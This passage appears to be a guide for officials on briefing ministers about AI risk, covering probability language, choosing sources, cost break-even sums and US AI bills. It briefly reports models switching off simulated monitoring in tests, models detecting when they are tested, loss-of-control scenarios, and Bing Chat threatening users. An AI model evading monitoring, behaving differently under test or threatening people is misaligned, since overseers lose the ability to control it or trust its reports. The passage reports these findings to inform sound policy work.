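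An epistemic status note usually mixes likelihood and confidence. "Fairly confident" at the top of a forum post could mean that the author thinks the conclusion is 80% likely, or that the author has studied the subject for years. The note may also cover a dozen claims at once, whereas an intelligence analyst would rate each main judgement separately. The imaginary post about AI testing did better, because its author gave probabilities of 70% and 10% for two claims and admitted that the second number was a guess.

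Its author also wrote, "I've done about 20 hours of reading, and I don't work at a lab." This describes the author, but a minister needs to know about the evidence. An official could instead write, "Our confidence is low because we have not seen the developers' own test results," so the minister also knows what to ask the developers for.

### What happens to the AI figures

The table below puts some well-known estimates into official words.

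| Estimate | UK term | US term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%: extinction caused by AI by 2100 (median superforecaster, 2022) | Remote chance | None, as the scale starts at 1% |
| 3%: the same event (median AI expert, 2022) | Remote chance | Almost no chance |
| 10%: existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century (Ord, 2020) | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 62%: an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (median expert, 2026) | Likely | Likely |

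The experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but a British analyst would call both a "remote chance". The term would also cover both 5% and one in a million, which differ by a factor of 50,000. Such differences seldom matter for ordinary intelligence questions, but a decision about a treaty to halt AI development could depend on them, and then the official has to give the numbers.

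"Highly unlikely" is the correct term for the 10%, but people ordinarily use that phrase for things they don't intend to plan for. If a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing this year, a British analyst would have to call the collapse "highly unlikely", but no minister would keep the bridge open.

Kent noticed the same problem at 30%. He wrote in a footnote that if something important has a 30% chance of being true, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the analyst intends. He thought a few more words would solve this. For example, he wanted readers to understand that an "unlikely" attack still had about a one in four chance of happening. An official can do this for AI by writing "about a 10% chance, which intelligence analysts would call highly unlikely", and then describing the harm.

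Using the stronger term "realistic possibility" instead would quadruple the stated probability. It might get closer to the reaction the writer wants, but a minister who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to distrust the rest of the brief.

### Experiments with words and numbers

People who object to percentages often argue that the numbers create an illusion of rigour and so encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers of about the rank of colonel. The officials read about imaginary operations and rated their support for each from 1 to 7. In one scenario, special forces had a plan to rescue three hostages in Syria. Half the officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if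 they were, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. The others read the same scenario with 65% and 80% in place of those words.

The percentages did not increase average support for acting in any group. In the first group of 208 officials, who also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces, average support was 0.1 points lower with percentages, which could easily be chance. In the second group of 199, it fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. However, the second group saw only one version of the hostage scenario, the one that had produced the largest fall in the first group, so the finding that percentages make officials more cautious depends heavily on that scenario. In a parallel experiment with 1,458 members of the public, average support fell by about half a point across all the scenarios combined.

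Friedman and colleagues don't know why this happened. Perhaps readers who are given numbers can multiply them. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the overall chance of success is only 52%, which is hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely". If so, numbers would also help a minister with an argument like Carlsmith's. But nothing in the hostage story had a probability near 3%, so the experiment can't show how officials would react to a small chance of an enormous harm.

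In a second experiment, the same 208 officials estimated probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven terms. They gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the officials who used words. The researchers had to convert the words into numbers to score them, and other conversion methods reduced the gap in scores to between 6% and 11%. Among the better half of the forecasters, the difference was not significant.

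These results suggest that a brief should show readers a number, but the writer should be wary of inventing one. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

The best evidence on how readers interpret probability words comes from climate science. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret the panel's sentences. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's scale when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

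These readers overestimated small probabilities, which complicates the worry about "highly unlikely". But someone can overestimate a probability and still take the phrase as advice to ignore it.

Agencies could also choose better words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the way people use the terms. Readers understood these scales better than the ones then in use at the climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. The UK government now says its yardstick follows readers' ordinary understanding as closely as possible. But a minister shouldn't have to remember any scale, and putting the number in the sentence avoids the need.

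### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have a shared account of AI risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It expresses uncertainty differently in different places.

Some forecasts use numbers. For example, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. A British analyst would call 20% "highly unlikely" but would have no term for 8%, which falls in a gap between the ranges that the standard terms cover.

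The report also has four scenarios for the years to 2030, from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and calls them all "plausible". Its summary describes it as plausible that progress "could" slow, continue or accelerate. Kent told analysts to avoid doubling up words for possibility like this, as in "it might be possible". The scenarios are detailed enough to be useful for planning, but "plausible" doesn't help an official decide which to plan for first.

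The section on loss of control, where AI systems escape human control and people can't easily regain it, gives no probability. It reports that some experts think this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. It is much more specific about the evidence. For instance, models have switched off simulated monitoring in laboratory tests, but there is too little evidence to tell whether such behaviour will become a serious danger.

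In an intelligence analyst's terms, Bengio and colleagues explain why confidence is low and leave the likelihood open. That's reasonable for a document whose contributors disagree so much. An official can use its evidence and write "low confidence", but shouldn't turn "some experts consider this plausible" into "likely".

### A model sentence

If a brief needs a probability, the official can put the word, the number, the confidence and the reason together:

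> AI is likely to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (median forecasts of 62% and 70%), but our confidence is low because nobody has a track record of forecasting such events decades ahead.

The word is correct on both official scales, and the numbers show what it means. The minister can see from the reason given that a new survey might produce different figures. For American intelligence readers, the official should start a new sentence at "our confidence".

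Officials may worry that admitting low confidence will make the minister trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on a similar question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of giving a numerical range. The participants were members of the public reading about facts such as unemployment figures, so ministers might react differently to a forecast. Still, the result is a reason to give a numerical range when one is available.

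False precision is a common fault in statements of likelihood. An official can report a survey's median of 62% exactly, since that is a fact about the survey. If the department's own estimate is 62%, "about 60%" would be better unless someone can justify the extra two points.

Giving a median without its range can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. In the International AI Safety Report, experts give even odds that AI will score 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier by September 2026. A reader who had seen only the median would not have known how much sooner the experts thought AI might reach 75%.

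"Possible" causes the most confusion. Kent reserved it for events whose odds nobody could estimate, but photo interpreters at the time used it for the explanation they thought most reasonable. A recent opinion piece in The Cipher Brief defines it as 30% to 50%. If a brief says only that AI could "possibly" cause human extinction, one minister may take that to mean 40% and another one in a million. When the official can't estimate the probability, it is clearer to write "we cannot estimate how likely this is" and explain why the minister should act anyway.

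## Choosing sources an official can cite

Ireland's guidance has officials imagine a minister asking "Says who?" Rationalists try to put every step of an argument on the page, so that readers can check it without caring who wrote it. But a minister usually can't check the steps, and will have to name a source in public.

### Checking the argument or naming the source

Yudkowsky explained the rationalist view in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. A famous geologist and a 14-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But suppose both then make equally good technical cases, and their references check out. The geologist's fame now adds very little. It mattered only because experts tend to believe things for good reasons, and the listener has now seen the reasons. In symbols:

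P(true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky adds two qualifications that matter in government. The listener must know enough to follow the argument, which is otherwise just "impressive noises". An expert is also more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out. Most ministers can't judge a technical argument about how AI models learn, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning they should still consider who is making it.

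The funder Open Philanthropy turned the rationalist view into advice for writers in Luke Muehlhauser's December 2017 guide to "reasoning transparency". Muehlhauser starts from the reader's wish to know how far to change their mind. He recommends opening with a summary that links to the full argument, showing which considerations matter most, and stating how confident you are in each major claim and what supports it.

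Muehlhauser lists 18 kinds of support for a claim, including careful reading of a study you are qualified to judge, a quick skim of one you are not qualified to judge, and a source you have forgotten but remember trusting. In a report on insomnia, he introduced one claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". Elsewhere he warned that his cost estimates came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. He notes that such phrases rarely appear in scientific papers.

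Admissions like "I haven't checked" would be even rarer in a submission, but they help the official writing it see which claim to check first. The official has to leave that claim out until someone finds a better source, because a minister can't cite a researcher's vague memory of a conversation in Parliament.

### From government reports to forum posts

The best source depends on the claim. An incident record can show that something happened once, and a signed statement can show that the people who signed it are worried. For the broader claim that advanced AI could do serious harm, the order below usually works. A system card is a company's description of a new model and its safety tests, and a preprint is a paper that researchers post before peer review.

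| Rank | Source | Why an official might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government and international reports | Governments commissioned them or nominated contributors | They take months to write, and cautious wording can hide disagreement |
| 2 | Peer-reviewed papers | Independent experts have read them | Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments, and newer models may behave differently |
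| 3 | Company system cards | They contain test results that nobody else has | The company chooses the tests and what to publish |
| 4 | Incident records | They describe real events | They miss unreported incidents and dangers without precedent |
| 5 | Preprints | They often contain the newest research | Nobody has to check them before they appear |
| 6 | Expert statements | The minister may recognise the names | They give a conclusion without the evidence |
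| 7 | Forum posts | They may contain the fullest argument | Anyone can post, sometimes under a pseudonym |

Even the sources at the top of the list need careful wording. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, warns that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that some results are too sensitive to publish. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one. A minister can therefore say that the institute found a problem in a model, but not that it found the model safe.

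An official who cites a system card relies on the company's word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic's safety policy only 50% for outside replication, because the company promises to publish key material but doesn't require anyone else to repeat the tests. Companies can also change their documents. *Silent Revision* (2026) is a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, and an official who cites a framework should keep a dated copy.

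Incident records would rank higher if they were more complete. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents.

Preprints are hard to avoid. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), itself a preprint, covers 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to US agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Preprints made up 41.9% of the comments' citations to research articles. By the time of the study, 43.5% of those preprints had passed peer review, and some of the others may have been too new to have done so. An official should look for a published version first, but refusing all preprints would rule out much of the research.

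Peer review doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the work. In the pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie's conclusion that such checks can't be common is slightly too strong, because with a sample of ten the true share could be as high as 28%.

Navaie's remedy is ECAISA, a code of eight principles for AI safety and alignment research. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against it, including on whether its claims had been independently verified and how fully the researchers had accounted for uncertainty. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Safety claims would need stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less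 than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose a similar figure for AI, because there are no failure statistics to base it on.

Following the code would let an outsider check how researchers had reached a conclusion, which would help officials because they could then cite somebody other than the author. It wouldn't certify an AI system as safe. Navaie has so far tried the scoring on only eight papers.

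Forum posts rank last because a minister would have trouble defending a citation to one, however good its reasoning. An official can still use them to find arguments and links to higher-ranked sources.

### The extinction statement

The best-known expert statement on AI risk is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble was more than twice as long. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts were concerned. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and the heads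 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

García Martínez compares two ways of opening a briefing. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the parliamentarian asks how, and she has to prove it as an adviser to a campaign group, with no scientific authority. In the second, she quotes the statement and hands over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians read down it, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there.

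The second opening works better because it begins with the claim that these people signed this sentence, which anyone can check within a minute. A parliamentarian who thinks the danger is absurd then has to explain why people who build the technology would sign it. García Martínez says she asked herself what was driving their concern, and she can go on to her argument from there. She hasn't yet proved that AI could cause extinction, and she'll have to argue for that if she asks for something expensive. The comparison rests on her own impressions. A third of the lawmakers she met went on to back ControlAI's campaign, but nobody has tested the two openings against each other.

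She attributes the 2023 statement to Nobel Prize winners, among others, but Hinton and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the best-known laureates on the list, didn't win their prizes until 2024. An official who borrows her wording should correct this, because a hostile questioner could point it out.

A more serious objection to relying on signatures is that authority, on Yudkowsky's account, is only indirect evidence, and a long list of names can make that evidence look stronger than it is. Many signatories have read the same papers and talked to each other, so, like Ann, Bob and Carol, they may be repeating one piece of evidence. The brief should therefore give a reason for the concern as well as the names.

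Another objection is that some signatories profit from AI. Parliamentarians have suggested to García Martínez that chief executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good defence of Hinton and those employees, but it doesn't show the chief executives' motives. An official can list each signatory's employer, as the Center for AI Safety does, and let the minister judge.

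The statement also hides disagreement. It contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%. It leaves out the views of experts who think extinction very unlikely, as some in the 2022 forecasting tournament did. An official can cite the statement to show that prominent people take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence for any of the options in a submission.

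### How much evidence to demand

Some people want evidence of actual harm before a government acts, and a list of signatories can't provide it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had written to him saying there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

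*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that won't require disclosure until it has evidence of harm may never get that evidence, because companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good record can also mislead: the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

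Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Poor evidence may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it's a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because rules such as a duty to report incidents produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, and by their count Britain had adopted only one by February 2025, setting up the AI Security Institute. The institute still can't make a company disclose anything, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

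Critics might object that the list would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if a government adopts stricter rules because of the new information, evidence-based policy is working as intended. They also call the cost of registering models negligible, which is easy to accept, though a similar claim about all 15 requirements together would be much harder to accept.

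They are suspicious of some calls for evidence because tobacco and oil companies used similar language to delay regulation. They criticize, for example, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, five of whom had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count as evidence not only observed harm but also historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and tests in which people try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. The comparison overstates how well AI researchers can predict harm, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has one for how an advanced AI system will behave.

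Bommasani and colleagues draw on the first International AI Safety Report to divide risks by how clear the evidence is. There is clear evidence of harm from scams and biased systems, for example, while the evidence for loss of control is "unclear but growing". They recommend that companies publish more about their safety practices, and that governments support outside testing, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. Casper and colleagues list all of these measures too, so the two groups disagree less about what to do next than their arguments suggest.

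*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two views of who should have to prove what under stricter rules. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a system is dangerous enough to justify something like a pause. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence that their systems are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes further and demands proof "beyond a shadow of doubt" that a company's research won't kill everyone. Current tests can't prove that a danger is absent, so this standard would in practice halt the research, much as requiring proof of catastrophe would halt regulation.

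*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that, where possible, officials decide before testing begins what evidence they need, and take into account how severe and reversible a mistake would be. By this standard, a £2 million consultation needs much less evidence than a treaty to halt AI development.

In the comments to regulators that Tran and colleagues studied, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those of equal length from businesses, and those from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which may be a way to delay regulation. But citation counts can't establish a motive, and a company may describe its own experience without citing anything.

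### Measured results

One explanation for the AI safety community's influence is that it gave governments measurements. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports on a British workshop of 13 researchers, regulators and others. Participants credited the community with helping to bring about national AI safety institutes and regular summits. It had offered numerical test results, practical proposals such as requiring experts to try to make a model misbehave, and additions to existing rules instead of sweeping new ones.

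This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The workshop was mainly about people's relationships with AI systems, and most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory. The main example of measured evidence is the British institute's own testing, which came after the government founded the institute in November 2023 and so can't explain that decision. The extinction statement, which contained no measurements, had appeared six months before the founding. Test results may better explain why governments kept listening than why they started.

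Officials also need to check numbers. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that developers can present benchmark scores as progress on safety when the scores don't show it. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many tests of model harmlessness mostly measured capability. An official who receives a score should ask what the test measured and whether rewording the prompts would change the result.

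### Sourcing three claims

Suppose the official writing about outside testers has three claims to source, starting with "AI models can often tell when someone is testing them". Bommasani and colleagues reported this in June 2025 and warned that tests could therefore underestimate the harm a model might do. Their report is a good source because a governor requested it and outside experts reviewed a draft. The official should add that the report described the effects as benign at the time and, because it is 18 months old, ask the AI Security Institute for a newer result.

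"AI can help terrorists make biological weapons" is too broad for the available source. In the April 2025 system card for two of its models, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues quote the passage, but the official should cite the card itself and check what later cards report. The claim then becomes:

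> In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

The minister may fairly object that this relies on the company's own tests. The objection is also a reason to consult on using outside testers.

The claim that fails is "There is a 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe". It comes from *Cheat Sheet*, an online set of talking points for people meeting legislators, which lists it as a key statistic and attributes it to the head of Anthropic. Finding a recording of him saying it wouldn't help much, because that would prove only that he holds the opinion. Like any one person's p(doom), the figure should stay out of the submission unless the official can explain it. If the minister needs to know that AI developers themselves are worried, the official can write:

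> In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

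## Turning a warning into options

A British parliamentarian once interrupted a briefing on superintelligent AI to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" They said they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. García Martínez recounts this as a criticism of her own briefing in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and she now mentions possible next steps much earlier.

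Her organisation, ControlAI, did offer parliamentarians one action: supporting a campaign statement. More than 100 had done so by February 2026. Their support shows colleagues that they are worried, and after the first 40 or 50 names, supporters began introducing her to others. But the statement doesn't specify what its proposed "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" should require, so an official who fully agrees with it still has to work out the policy.

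The argument that AI is the world's most important problem also gives officials no options. It ranks problems, which helps a donor who can move money between them, but an official has to choose between measures, usually within the powers of one department. The world's largest problem might have no measure worth paying for this year, while a much smaller one has a cheap and reliable fix.

Jason Green-Lowe, who lobbied Congress as head of the Center for AI Policy, thinks the AI safety community missed a chance in spring 2023. Warnings from prominent AI figures had alarmed Congress, but the community had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote one. He wrote this in 2025 while raising money for an organisation that drafts model legislation, so he had a reason to think drafts matter. Still, two senators published a one-page framework in September 2023 and, by his account, never turned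 it into a bill.

### Who decides, and what happens otherwise

A brief should name the person who can act and the power they would use, both of which are missing from a recommendation like "Governments should require outside testing". Britain's technology secretary, for example, can open a consultation but needs Parliament to create a new legal duty.

The brief should also specify who would do the work. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes a LessWrong user's conversations with people involved in writing bills that would create federally licensed testers. Some of them wanted to license only for-profit organisations, or to exclude groups that take money from funders with ties to AI companies. Either rule might shut out experienced nonprofit testers such as METR. Nobody can check these private conversations, but a writer who asks only for "independent testing"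 has no say in such details.

The next thing to describe is what will happen if the decision-maker does nothing. This do-nothing baseline has to include changes that are already on the way. In the United States in December 2026, there are plenty:

- California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
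- The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports.

These measures reduce what a new law can add. Suppose the auditors would catch six out of ten dangerous faults without a federal testing law and eight with one. The law's benefit is the two additional faults caught.

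The baseline can also get worse. A company can drop a voluntary wait when a competitor catches up, and California's law will work only as well as it is enforced. A brief should therefore separate what companies must do from what they have only promised, and say when the list was compiled, because it could be out of date within weeks.

### Options that differ in kind

Waiting periods of 30, 60 and 90 days are one option with three settings. A minister who sees only those can choose how long to wait, but not a different approach. Incident reporting, outside testing and a waiting period are three different options. Incident reports show the government what has gone wrong, outside testers look for faults before they do harm, and a waiting period gives people time to fix what the testers find.

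García Martínez advises deciding early which parts of a proposal are essential. In her example, a supporter of carbon pricing who thinks either a tax or tradable permits would work can give way on that choice to gain support. The length of a waiting period is probably negotiable, but the testers' access to the model isn't, because without it a company could wait 60 days and learn nothing.

Every option needs a cost estimate, including those the writer dislikes. British officials must produce a final impact assessment for a regulation unless its impact is below £10 million. The Regulatory Policy Committee first examines an earlier version, as the government explains in *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny*. The committee gives that version a green rating only if the reasons for acting, the options and the choice between them are all fit for purpose.

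### The break-even sum

Officials can usually estimate the cost of a safety measure more easily than its benefit. A break-even sum shows how large the benefit would have to be:

break-even cut in yearly risk = yearly cost of the measure / loss from the accident

Suppose, for illustration, that outside testing costs £200 million a year and could prevent an accident that would cost £500 billion. Testing pays for itself if it cuts the chance of that accident each year by at least 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500 (£200 million divided by £500 billion).

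The sum depends only on the difference that testing would make, so it doesn't need anyone's p(doom). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He has a commercial interest in believing that companies can build AI safely, but a sceptic can still accept this part of his argument.

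The chance of an accident still matters in one way, because testing can't remove more risk than there is.

| Yearly chance of the accident without testing | Share of that risk testing must remove |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.04% | All of it |
| 0.01% | Testing can't pay for itself |

Two advisers who put the yearly chance of such an accident at 2% and 0.4% can both support testing if they expect it to prevent at least one in ten, so the minister doesn't have to decide which of them is right. A third adviser whose estimate is 0.01% would still object. The minister then knows that the argument is about whether the risk is above 0.04% a year, and can ignore disagreement among the higher estimates in the table.

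Existing forecasts help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's 62% forecast of a deadly or very costly AI-caused event by the end of 2050 comes to about 4% a year if spread evenly. If one in 20 of those events cost £500 billion, the yearly chance of such a loss would be about 0.2%, and testing would have to prevent a fifth of those losses. The one-in-20 figure is a guess that an economist or an insurer could help improve.

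When comparing two measures, the official should check whether the more expensive one reduces risk enough to justify its extra cost. If incident reporting costs £20 million a year, choosing testing instead costs another £180 million. To justify that, testing has to cut the risk by 0.036 percentage points more than reporting would. Without this check, an expensive package could pass even if one cheap part of it provides all the risk reduction.

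The sum works badly when people can't agree on the value of the loss. Suppose a department values each life at £2 million. The extinction of Britain's roughly 70 million people would then be a loss of £140 trillion, and testing would break even if it cut the yearly risk by 1 in 700,000. A measure that costs 100 times as much would need a cut of only 1 in 7,000. Nobody can tell whether either measure would reduce the risk by that much, and counting future generations would make almost any measure look worthwhile. It's better to base the sum on a large accident that people can price, and to discuss extinction separately.

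The sum can also leave out people who pay for testing or are harmed by delay. If the government spends £20 million on testing and developers spend the other £180 million, a sum that counts only public money includes just a tenth of the cost. It may also omit a patient who gets a new drug later because of a waiting period. If only £20 billion of the £500 billion in losses would fall on Britain, testing has to cut the risk by a full percentage point for Britain's avoided losses to cover the £200 million cost. Whether to count losses abroad is a political choice, so the official should leave it to the minister.

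Finally, nobody will ever observe a cut in risk of 1 in 2,500. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of catastrophe also apply to forecasts of what testing would achieve. Testing could even be harmful, and ethanelasky worries that some of the smaller bills in Congress would increase the risk. A brief therefore has to explain how the measure would prevent the accident, as well as how much prevention would be enough.

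### The proposals before Congress

American legislators have already written a wide range of options. These were the main ones in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare three of the bills. Details of the other options come from Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) and Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

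| Proposal | Main measures | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent testing, but no binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent testing, and approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
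| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on the pace of development | The Commerce Secretary |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies, and federal law overrides state AI laws | The federal government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

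None of these is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Talks on the Senate draft had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, and Democrats will then control both houses. Most members therefore have to decide which text to support next year and what to change in it first.

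Amodei's November outline contains many of the same proposals. He wants risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

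The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the speed limit. It would let the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, CAISI, restrict how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the work. However, Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. If it became law in June 2027, most of its provisions would start in December 2028, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

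### A worked page

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have asked for comments on their plans, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A staffer could use that request to ask a House member to make a decision. The costs, loss and deadline below are hypothetical.

> We need your decision by 18 December on what to ask the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act to change, so that they can use your comments before the new Congress. We recommend option 3 below, a 60-day wait before a developer uses a much stronger model to build the next one, starting 90 days after the bill becomes law. Developers use AI to help build new AI, and a model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor before anyone notices. The draft would let the government slow this work, but most of its measures start after 18 months.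 Option 1 is to ask for no change, which adds no cost. Three states have reporting laws and Anthropic waits 14 days by choice, but its competitors could use a new model at once. Option 2 is to start incident reporting early, at $20 million a year. The government would learn about failures sooner, but only after they happen. Option 3 would give outside testers 60 days with each much stronger model before it helps build another. It would cost $300 million a year, mostly from delays to US companies, and foreign developers would not have to wait. Option 4 is to require approval before a company releases an advanced model, at $900 million a year. This would protect the public from unsafe products, but a company could still use an unreleased model for research. We left out a ban on superintelligence because it has its own bill. We prefer option 3 because it acts before a fault can spread. It would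 pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident by 0.06 percentage points. We think that is plausible, but our confidence is low because nobody has tried a compulsory wait. We would suggest a shorter wait if testers could finish in two weeks, and we would prefer option 2 if foreign developers were close enough to take the lead during the wait.

The last paragraph serves the same purpose as a rationalist's cruxes. The page doesn't include a p(doom), and someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still choose option 3 because of the $500 billion accident.

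### When the middle option is too weak

Some campaigners distrust lists like this one. When the options run from doing nothing to a ban or a licence, anything in between looks moderate, whether or not it would work. An official can create this impression deliberately by including an extreme option that the minister is certain to reject.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published it in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

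Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had tried to prevent this kind of compromise with a September letter to the Senate. ARI (2026) and other organisations set out a minimum for any federal law: binding government standards, compulsory independent testing, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. On this view, a bill that falls short may be worse than no bill, particularly if it replaces stronger state laws.

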